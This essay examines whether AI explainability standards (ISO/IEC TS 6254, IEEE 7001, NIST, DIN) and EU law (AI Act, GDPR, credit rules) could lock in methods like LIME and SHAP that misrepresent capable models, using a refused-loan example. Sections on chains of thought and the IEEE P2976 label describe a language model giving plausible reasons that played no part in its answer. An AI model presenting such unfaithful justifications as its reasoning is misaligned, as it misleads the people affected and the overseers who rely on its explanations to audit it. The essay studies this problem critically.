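# Could technical standards for AI explanations entrench methods that fail on capable models?

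## Explanations, standards and how a method can become fixed

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it, such as why a credit model refused a loan or why a diagnostic model flagged a scan. People ask for explanations because they cannot find the reasons by inspecting the system. A modern neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and hardly any of them means something on its own. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many explanation methods, which are procedures for producing explanations. Meanwhile, lawmakers and standards bodies have started to specify when a firm owes someone an explanation and what makes it adequate.

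A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, guidance or terms for a product or process. Standards usually codify practice that engineers already trust, but explanation methods are less settled. The best-known ones date from 2016 and 2017, and they may or may not work well on a capable model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as a current reasoning model or agent. If a standard required one of these methods and researchers later showed that it gives wrong explanations of what drives such models, firms might keep using it. This would be entrenchment, which means that a method, or a metric for judging methods, stays in required or customary use after evidence shows that it fails.

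### One refused loan, explained several ways

Suppose a lender uses a model small enough to fit in a table, which scores applicants on income and savings. The lender grants a loan at 55 points or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has £4,000 saved scores 30, so the lender refuses the loan.

| | Savings below £14,000 | Savings of £14,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Income below £45,000 | 30 points | 70 points |
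| Income of £45,000 or more | 58 points | 82 points |

A model this small is inherently readable, because the lender can hand the applicant the table, which shows everything the model does. Short decision trees and simple credit scorecards are readable in the same way. Most explanation methods are meant for models whose tables have hundreds of dimensions, too many for anyone to take in. These methods produce post hoc explanations, which means someone applies them after the fact to a model that people can't read directly.

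Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used version. For the refused applicant, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggested estimating how well the formula fits and showing the user that estimate.

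*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. It starts from the average, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected score. That change depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so the Shapley value averages over all orders.

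If the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common, the average score is 60. The expected score is 50 for an applicant known only to have low income, and 44 for one known only to have low savings. For an applicant known to have both, the actual score is 30.

| Order of revealing | Change credited to income | Change credited to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 50 − 60 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
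| Savings, then income | 30 − 44 = −14 | 44 − 60 = −16 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −12 | −18 |

The two values add up to −30, the applicant's score minus the average score. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted sum over every set S of the other features. Each term is v(S and i) − v(S), where v is the expected score given the features in the brackets. The term's weight is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software normally estimates the values, often by assuming that the features are independent.

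Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that a feature's value must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem applies only after somebody has decided what "not knowing" a feature means, which in practice means choosing a reference population. Uniqueness is attractive to anyone drafting a standard because it seems to single out the right answer, but the Shapley values depend on which population is chosen. Suppose the model and the applicant stay the same, but nine in ten people in the reference population now have low savings, whatever their income. The average score drops to 47.2, and the Shapley values become −13.6 for income and −3.6 for savings. Income has replaced savings as the main reason for the refusal.

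A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that a firm could give an affected person this kind of explanation without disclosing how its model works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The same counterfactual is true of the model in the table, and so is a second one, that the applicant would have received the loan with savings of £14,000.

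People read more into counterfactual explanations than they contain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old whom a bank turns down and advises to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that being 34 will make no difference. Both assumptions can be false for a complex model. The counterfactual was correct when she received it, but it doesn't show whether her plan will succeed.

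A lender might also give the whole file to a language model, which writes out its reasoning before it recommends a refusal. This text, called the model's chain of thought, looks like a ready-made explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions such accounts because a language model generates them by the same process as any other output, without access to information about that process. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' self-explanations helped other models predict their behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So the text carries information about behaviour, though a text that helps with prediction can still leave out the factor that decided a given case.

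Internal interpretability examines a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers may train a small classifier to detect whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information, or alter that activity and observe the output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In one result it cites, a language model represented true and false statements along distinct directions, and pushing its activity along such a direction could flip its answers. An auditor could use similar methods to test whether the lender's model has inferred the applicant's ethnicity from a surname, and whether suppressing that inference changes the recommendation. The auditor would need access to the model's internals, which an applicant never has.

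### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to readers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two, and that doing so is dangerous.

Suppose a lender's model bases its decision on an applicant's postcode, but the lender tells her that her savings were too low. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. She will probably accept it and not challenge the use of her postcode.

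Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed its decisions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words make no sense as reasons, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because its implausibility exposed a broken model. A reviewer who rejected explanations for not making sense would have discarded it.

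An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Lundberg and Lee had offered agreement with human intuition as a point in SHAP's favour, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that conflate faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. SHAP may still be faithful, but its agreement with intuition supports only its plausibility.

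Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations and sorted them into 41 groups of metrics. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness and 12 target plausibility, but few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, since every explanation simplifies, and they want a graded measure instead of a yes or no. If a standard says only that "explanations shall be faithful", somebody still has to choose a proxy and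 a pass mark.

### Ranks of standards and kinds of clause

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard gets its force from its rank and from the laws and contracts that refer to it.

At the world level, the core publications of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are its International Standards, which set out rules or guidelines for such things as products, test methods and management systems. A Technical Specification covers work still under technical development, or work on which agreement is not yet possible; ISO publishes it for immediate use and to collect feedback. A Technical Report only informs. The document on approaches to explainability that ISO (2025) issued with its sister body IEC, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, is a Technical Specification, so its rank already marks it as provisional.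 (EU law uses "technical specification" more loosely, for any document that prescribes technical requirements.)

The main standards bodies in Europe are CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, every member country must adopt a European Standard as its own national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. National bodies also stop their own work on a subject while the European standard is being prepared. European Standards are reviewed within five years of publication. A harmonised standard is a European Standard written at the European Commission's request to support a specific law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proving otherwise then falls on the authorities.

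Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, standards should also rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Faithfulness metrics that give conflicting results do not obviously fit that description.

A text's rank determines how much weight it carries, but what it can entrench depends on its wording. A clause can prescribe a method, as in "the lender shall report SHAP values". It can prescribe a metric, as in "deleting the three features that the explanation ranks highest shall lower the score by at least 20 points". It can also prescribe a result, as in "of the refused applicants who make the change the lender named, 95% shall obtain the loan on reapplying". A clause that prescribes a result is called performance-based, because it leaves the method open.

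A clause that requires a particular method becomes outdated when the method does. A clause that sets a metric allows any method that passes, but a flawed metric can exclude a better method just as effectively, and fewer people will notice. A performance-based clause requires a result, so an inspector needs some test of whether the firm achieved it. If only one test is in common use, that test in effect becomes the required metric.

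### Four links that can be checked

For a standard to entrench an explanation method or metric, four things have to happen. Each leaves evidence.

| Link | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A text names or favours a method or metric | A "shall" clause names SHAP or sets a pass mark on one metric; all worked examples use one family of methods | The text lists rival methods without ranking them, or states only a result |
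| 2. Law, certification or custom gives the text weight | A law presumes that followers comply; certifiers or supervisors check against the text; buyers put it in contracts | Firms ignore the text, or take another route at no extra cost |
| 3. Firms build on it | Software, training and approved model files depend on the method, and switching is expensive | Firms run several methods side by side and replace them cheaply |
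| 4. The evidence turns and the text or practice does not | Researchers show a failure on the kind of model in use, and the body reconfirms the text or firms carry on | The body revises or withdraws the text, or firms switch, soon after the failure becomes known |

It is easy to misidentify the cause at link three. Günther and colleagues attribute SHAP's wide use to its convenience and its ability to work with any model, so a survey that found SHAP in every bank would not show that a standard was responsible. To attribute its use to the standard, we would want evidence that SHAP became more entrenched after the standard was published, or that firms wanted to change methods and could not.

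Link four holds only if a standard keeps a method for the kinds of model on which it fails. A method may fail on a large language model and still serve well on a ten-variable scorecard, and a standard that keeps it for scorecards has not entrenched anything. Five years is a long interval in AI, but a member state or the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised European standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. ISO/IEC TS 6254 appeared in September 2025, too recently to show whether a failed method would be left in place, so for now most of the evidence on link four has to come from older standards in other fields.

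### The opposing worry

Loose wording is also risky. If a rule requires only a "meaningful" explanation, the firm can choose the one that makes it look best. The lender in the example could truthfully tell the applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning savings. Using SHAP, it could also truthfully give either income or savings as the main reason, depending on which reference population it chose.

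Researchers have documented that real methods also leave room to choose or manipulate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work in which different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same model on the same case, and they report frequent calls for unified evaluation standards. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which an adversary manipulated SHAP values or trained a model to have unstable counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues saw the availability of many counterfactuals as a strength and recommended giving people several, but a vague rule does not require a firm to do so.

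This is a serious argument for precision, and it is strongest where the firm picks the explanation and the recipient cannot check it. It is a weaker argument for naming a method, because a rule that named SHAP but left the reference population open would still let the lender choose the main reason it gives. Vague standards can also entrench a method. If most firms settle on the same convenient method and supervisors get used to seeing it, it can become a requirement in practice even though no rule names it.

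## What the international standards on explainability say

ISO/IEC (2025) published a Technical Specification, TS 6254, on the explainability of AI systems. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs. A free preview contains the 30 definitions and the opening clauses, but only headings and page numbers for the rest.

In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The clauses in the preview use "can" and set no "shall" requirements for anyone who builds, sells or uses an AI system, so a firm could hardly breach them. Any influence they have comes from how they define an explanation and which methods they list.

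### What counts as an explanation

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an AI system is explainable if a particular audience can understand the reasons for what it does. Those reasons can be either rationales or justifications. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected it. An explanation expresses either one in a way that people can understand.

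In the earlier example, a lender blamed an applicant's low savings for her refusal when its model had relied on her postcode. If low savings would be enough for a refusal under the lender's policy, the lender has given her a justification, which counts as an explanation under TS 6254 even though it is unfaithful to the model.

An older ISO/IEC definition, from the general AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, is stricter. It says an explainable system can "express important factors influencing the AI system results". The lender's statement about savings would fail this definition, because savings did not influence the result. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, reproduced the definition in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), six months before TS 6254 appeared, so both definitions are now in circulation.

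TS 6254 is broad because different people need different explanations. A developer fixing a model needs to know about its inner workings, while a loan applicant needs something she can understand and act on. ISO/IEC notes that when several inputs influenced a decision, an explanation can pick out the ones she controls and "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". Such an explanation sacrifices less faithfulness than a justification does, because the chosen inputs did influence the decision.

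TS 6254 lists three examples of what explainability helps achieve: finding out why a decision was wrong, checking that the system decided on proper grounds, and making people more confident in it. The first two need a rationale. A developer who debugs a model from a mere justification will look in the wrong place. A plausible justification could make people more confident in the system even when that confidence is undeserved.

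### Methods, tests and warnings in TS 6254

In the introduction, ISO/IEC describes the document as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that people can use to comply with regulatory requirements. The list is clause 9, and post hoc methods take up about nine of its roughly 25 pages, more than any other family. These methods are either local, which explain a single output, or global, which describe how the model works overall. The other families include error analysis and inherently interpretable models.

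TS 6254 also names particular methods. Its list of abbreviations includes the contrastive explanations method, which looks for the features that must be present and those that must be absent for an output to stay the same. Annex B illustrates the methods' properties over another ten pages.

Clause 7.4.2, on evaluating the explainability component, is about two pages long. Such an evaluation could measure "behavioural accuracy", which the standard defines as the match between the outcomes that an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. Testers might give people the explanation, ask them to predict the system's decisions and count how often they are right.

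An unfaithful explanation can do well on such a test. Suppose a model refuses all 50 applicants from one postcode and accepts all 50 from another. In the first postcode, 45 applicants have low savings, and in the second, 5 do. Someone told that the model refuses people with low savings would predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, although the model did not use savings. The definitions do not cover faithfulness or set a pass mark for behavioural accuracy.

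Annex C covers concerns and limitations. It is informative, which in ISO's usage means it contains no requirements. In the March 2025 draft, where the annex fills the same four pages as in the published standard, its section headings include "Confirmation bias", "Over-interpretation" and "Information overload", and one section concerns "excessive persuasion". These are sensible warnings about how people read explanations and how firms present them, but none of the headings concerns a method that misrepresents the model, which would mislead even a careful reader.

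### Texts that ask for accuracy

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, makes the clearest demand for faithfulness. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended audience should understand these reasons, that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and that the system should operate only within the limits of its design and confidence. They call the third principle explanation accuracy, and point out that the first two alone would allow an explanation that is clear but wrong.

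Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. An explanation is accurate if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not that answer is right. They warn that an inaccurate explanation of an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again could contribute to a miscarriage of justice.

The principles set no metric for explanation accuracy, because researchers were still developing such metrics and any one metric seemed unlikely to suit every case. For example, the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" might score badly on accuracy because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but a short message is the right one in an emergency. The principles are advice in a research report and are not binding.

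IEEE, the engineers' professional association, went further and wrote requirements. Its standard 7001 describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE 2021). *IEEE P7001* (2021), an account of the draft by members of the drafting group, describes a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. These are users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 an interactive visualisation. At levels 3 and 4 the system must answer "why" and "what if" questions. For accident investigators, level 1 is a recording device, and by level 4 the device must record the reasons for high-level decisions. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group.

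The draft does not prescribe a method for producing explanations. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of an action, and the drafters explain that false or deceptive information does not comply. But a system meets each level if the required property is demonstrably present. An assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers "why" questions, but needs a further test to learn whether the answers are true, and the levels do not include one. The drafters cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

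*DIN SPEC 92001-3* (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023) is a guide from DIN, the German standards institute, that sets out criteria for explainability. A DIN SPEC ranks below a full German standard, and a small group can write one without the agreement of all interested parties. This one is current and free. DIN (2023) states in the scope that the document "is not a requirements specification", though it is meant as a basis for writing specific requirements later.

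DIN's clause on the qualities of an explanation has separate headings for "Fidelity and accuracy" and "Psychological appropriateness", which is close to the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Adriano Lucieri, one of the drafters, later worked with Dembinsky on the review of explanation metrics, which documents how unsettled the measurement of fidelity is.

### Texts that classify or document

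ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a full International Standard, so it ranks above TS 6254. It is also a European Standard, which national bodies had to adopt by May 2026, but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard. It classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system, from the system's intended uses and training data to how much the organisation paid the people who labelled the data. Not every element applies in every case, and an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each one.

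The standard concerns documents about a system, not explanations of particular outputs. Our lender could list the model's inputs, describe its training data and publish its error rates without telling any applicant why it refused her. 12792 is therefore unlikely to entrench an explanation method. It could still help an auditor, who might learn from the lender's documents that postcode was among the inputs.

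IEEE's guide 2894 comes closer to recommending methods. According to its abstract, the guide describes types of explanation method, the situations each type applies to, and how to evaluate performance (IEEE, 2024). A guide suggests approaches without requiring them, but matching methods to situations gives a firm more direction than a plain list does. Those matches can go out of date when the models used in a situation change.

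IEEE may later publish a firmer standard. Its *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is still a project, P2976, with no published text. It is meant to set mandatory requirements for a method or system "to be recognized as explainable", with separate grades for partial and full explainability. IEEE first authorised the work in February 2021, as IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), and gave it until the end of 2025. It issued a new authorisation under the present title in November 2025.

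### Language models

None of these texts is mainly about language models, and the oldest predate their wide use. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues described a two-way explanation, in which the machine asks clarifying questions and suggests new lines of inquiry, and said they knew of no existing example. People now have such conversations with chatbots every day.

The same change has affected IEEE 7001, whose scope includes chatbots. Its drafters regarded answering "why" and "what if" questions as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Current language models answer both fluently, so a system built on one could easily be shown to have this ability. It is as hard as before to establish whether the answers are honest. The working group had debated the related problem that an explanation, unlike a raw log, contains the system's interpretation of events, which can introduce errors.

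TS 6254 is recent enough that it could have covered large language models explicitly, but none of its headings mention them. Its list of abbreviations also omits them, though it includes convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images. The definitions are broad enough to apply to language models, since a system's decision can be a sentence. Clause 9.5.7, about a page long, is titled "Rationale generation as auxiliary output", which would fit a model that writes out reasons alongside its answer.

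Under ISO/IEC's definition, a rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. If a language model recommends refusing a loan and adds a sensible reason that played no part in the recommendation, it has produced a justification, not a rationale. Nobody can tell the two apart by reading the text. The clause just before it, 9.5.6, is titled "Rationale-based processing", which suggests a system that decides on the basis of its rationale. A chain of thought could belong under either heading, depending on whether the answer depends on it. An auditor would need to run experiments on the model to find out.

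ISO/IEC 12792 discusses general-purpose models, but only their documentation. A firm that builds such a model into its own product can refer to the developer's documentation and leave out whatever is irrelevant to its use.

| Text and status | Does it name methods? | Does it name metrics? | Does it ask for faithfulness? | Does it deal with large language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (Technical Specification, 2025) | Yes, in an open list | Defines behavioural accuracy, with no pass mark | Not by definition: a justification is enough | No heading names them; 9.5.7 could cover their stated reasons |
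| ISO/IEC 12792 (International Standard, 2025) | No, it lists information to disclose | None for explanations in its headings | No | Covers documentation of general-purpose models |
| NIST's four principles (report, 2021) | Yes, as examples, including LIME | Reviews work on them but sets none | Yes, as explanation accuracy | No |
| IEEE 7001 (standard, 2021) | No, it sets levels to reach | No, it tests whether a property is present | Yes, information must be honest | Chatbots are in scope, without special treatment |
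| IEEE 2894 (guide, 2024) | Matches types of method to situations | Covers evaluation; abstract names no metric | Not mentioned in its abstract | Not mentioned in its abstract |
| IEEE P2976 (project) | No published text | No published text | No published text | No published text |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 (guide, 2023) | Classifies them | Has a heading on fidelity and accuracy | Treats it as a quality, not a requirement | No heading names them |

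### A compliance menu or an open list

Clause 9 of TS 6254 can be read as a list of methods to choose from. A compliance officer who has to satisfy a regulator that a credit model is explainable could pick a post hoc method from it, run it and cite the clause in her file. The introduction supports this reading by offering approaches for complying with regulation, and distributors promote the text in similar terms. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), an announcement from the UK's national standards body, presents it as a way to "enhance compliance with regulations". iTeh, which resells ISO/IEC's text, recommends it to regulators and auditors who assess whether explanations are sufficient for compliance.

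The list of methods in TS 6254 could become more influential without any change in its wording. BSI describes TS 6254 as more detailed guidance to complement ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that firms can be certified against. If a certifier asks how a firm explains its models, the firm can conveniently cite a method from TS 6254. It would have to defend a newer method at greater length, even if that method were better. INCITS, a US standards body, has also adopted the text unchanged, which makes it easier to cite in the US.

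The wording better supports the opposing reading, that an open, non-binding list does not lock in any method. A firm that uses an unlisted method breaches no clause in the preview, and one that uses an inherently interpretable model can avoid post hoc methods while staying within the list. Listing rival methods without ranking them counts against entrenchment under the test for link one. TS 6254 is also provisional, because it is a technical specification rather than a full international standard.

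The published texts give little evidence that a standard has already locked in SHAP or any other single method. They give more reason to worry that a firm could keep using a discredited method on a capable model and still describe the result as an explanation in the sense of TS 6254. The list is open to new methods, but the previewed clauses include no condition under which an old one stops being suitable, and the definition of an explanation doesn't require the causes to be the real ones. The later clauses may narrow this gap, since the document is meant to give guidance on where each method applies.

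The wording of TS 6254 cannot show how people use its list of methods. Firms may ignore it, or auditors may treat it as a checklist. Use can also depart widely from the text, as in BSI's announcement, which illustrates the value of explainable AI with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit even though TS 6254 excludes descriptions of fairness frameworks from its scope. Better evidence would come from audit checklists, procurement contracts and firms' model files from before and after September 2025. If the same methods predominate in the files from both periods, the list probably did not lead firms to adopt them, though it might have made them harder to remove.

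P2976 could have a more direct effect than any of the published texts, because firms can ignore a list, but their customers may come to ask for a recognised label. If IEEE awards the label based on a faithfulness metric, the choice of metric will determine which methods earn it. If IEEE requires only that an explanation be present and understandable, a fluent language model may earn the label by giving reasons that had no effect on its answers.

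## European law and the standards written under it

A firm that follows a European harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives no such protection. CEN and CENELEC are now writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring.

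The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If the lender in the earlier example bought its scoring model from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation so that authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify products under EU law) can judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the relevance of its parameters and the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. A provider could describe that logic with SHAP values, with experiments on the model's internals or, for a small enough model, by printing the table.

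*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets smaller firms give this information on a simplified form. The Commission must design the form, and notified bodies must accept it. If the form had a box for "most important features", feature attribution would be the easiest answer for many small firms, although the Act never mentions it.

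The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make their systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its risks and, "where applicable", its ability to supply information that helps explain an output. That qualifier allows for a system with no explanation function. In the preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* gives the purpose as countering opacity and helping deployers meet their own obligations.

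Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to interpret its output correctly, for example by using available interpretation tools. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and be able to override the system. A loan officer who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation has not interpreted the output correctly.

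Only Article 86 is addressed to people like the refused applicant. Lawmakers added it late in the drafting (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). It entitles a person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most Annex III uses, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

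The phrase "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 is ambiguous. If a loan officer weighs a model's score alongside a payslip and a bank statement, the score is one element, but it is unclear whether the officer must also explain what produced the score.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14 along with the rest of the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that the standards were late, which suggests that they expect firms to rely heavily on the standards to comply.

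Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date stayed the same, so the right to an explanation formally applies from 2 August 2026. The right may have little practical effect at first, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then.

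Older systems have a further exemption. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules apply, its operators come under the Act only once its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives a provider some reason to leave an old system unchanged, including its explanation method. Replacing that method might count as a significant change, so a cautious provider may keep it.

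### General-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and these do not include explaining individual outputs. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's chart, *Comparison of transparency requirements under the EU AI Act and GDPR*, developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer can meet all these duties without knowing why a model gave a particular answer.

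The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, does not call for explanations of individual outputs either. Its safety chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure. The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, since the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards.

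Articles 13 and 14 apply to a general-purpose model when a firm builds it into a high-risk system. The firm selling the system must then make its outputs interpretable, but the model's developer holds most of the relevant knowledge. Under rules revised by the Omnibus, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the seller needs, and developers of general-purpose models cannot avoid this by releasing them under an open-source licence. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

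These agreements could determine which explanation methods a seller can use. If an agreement covers only the model's inputs and outputs, the seller can run LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search, or ask the model for its reasons, but can't use methods that examine the model's internals.

### The Court's demand for the real reasons

The EU had a rule on explaining automated decisions before the AI Act. Article 15(1)(h) of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and significantly affects them. Scholars disagreed on whether this was a right to an explanation or only to general information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article gives people a genuine right to an explanation.

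A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, the company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also gave her a score that showed her to be a very good credit risk, so the explanation supported granting her the contract.

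An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used. It could not argue that the system was too complex to explain. It also had to explain the difference between the result it had given her and the result of the real profiling.

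"Actually applied" is a demand for faithfulness, and it is stricter than TS 6254, under which a mere justification counts as an explanation.

The judgment also comes closer than the AI Act to favouring a type of method. The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered this as one possibility, but a company's lawyers may well choose it because it is the one kind of explanation that the EU's highest court has described as potentially sufficient.

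Relying on a counterfactual alone would be unwise. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that higher savings would have changed its decision, without mentioning that it also used her postcode. She would not know which of her data the lender had used, so the explanation would fall short of what the Court required.

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, but the Court of Justice gave her no general right to the material she would need to do that. If a company objects that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official or judge may therefore be the only outsider able to compare an explanation with the model, and the judgment specifies no test for doing so.

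### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, the national laws that implement the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, have given consumers a more specific right. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review.

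The GDPR right requires a fully automated decision, but the Court read this broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The directive requires only that automated processing was involved. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, because the directive already provides the right to an explanation.

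Górski also complains that the meaning of "logic" is unclear here. It could mean only the fact that the lender used AI, the general weight of each factor across all applicants, the influence of each factor in this case, or the complete formula. The choice may matter because Article 18(3) limits the assessment to information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant might argue that her postcode is none of these, but she will only think to do so if she learns from the explanation that the model used it.

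| Provision | Who owes it to whom | Purpose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider to authorities and notified bodies | To assess whether the system complies | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | To interpret outputs and use them appropriately | As for Article 11 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the people who oversee the system | To interpret outputs correctly and intervene | As for Article 11 |
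| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | To understand the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data to the person concerned | To understand the decision and contest it | 25 May 2018 |
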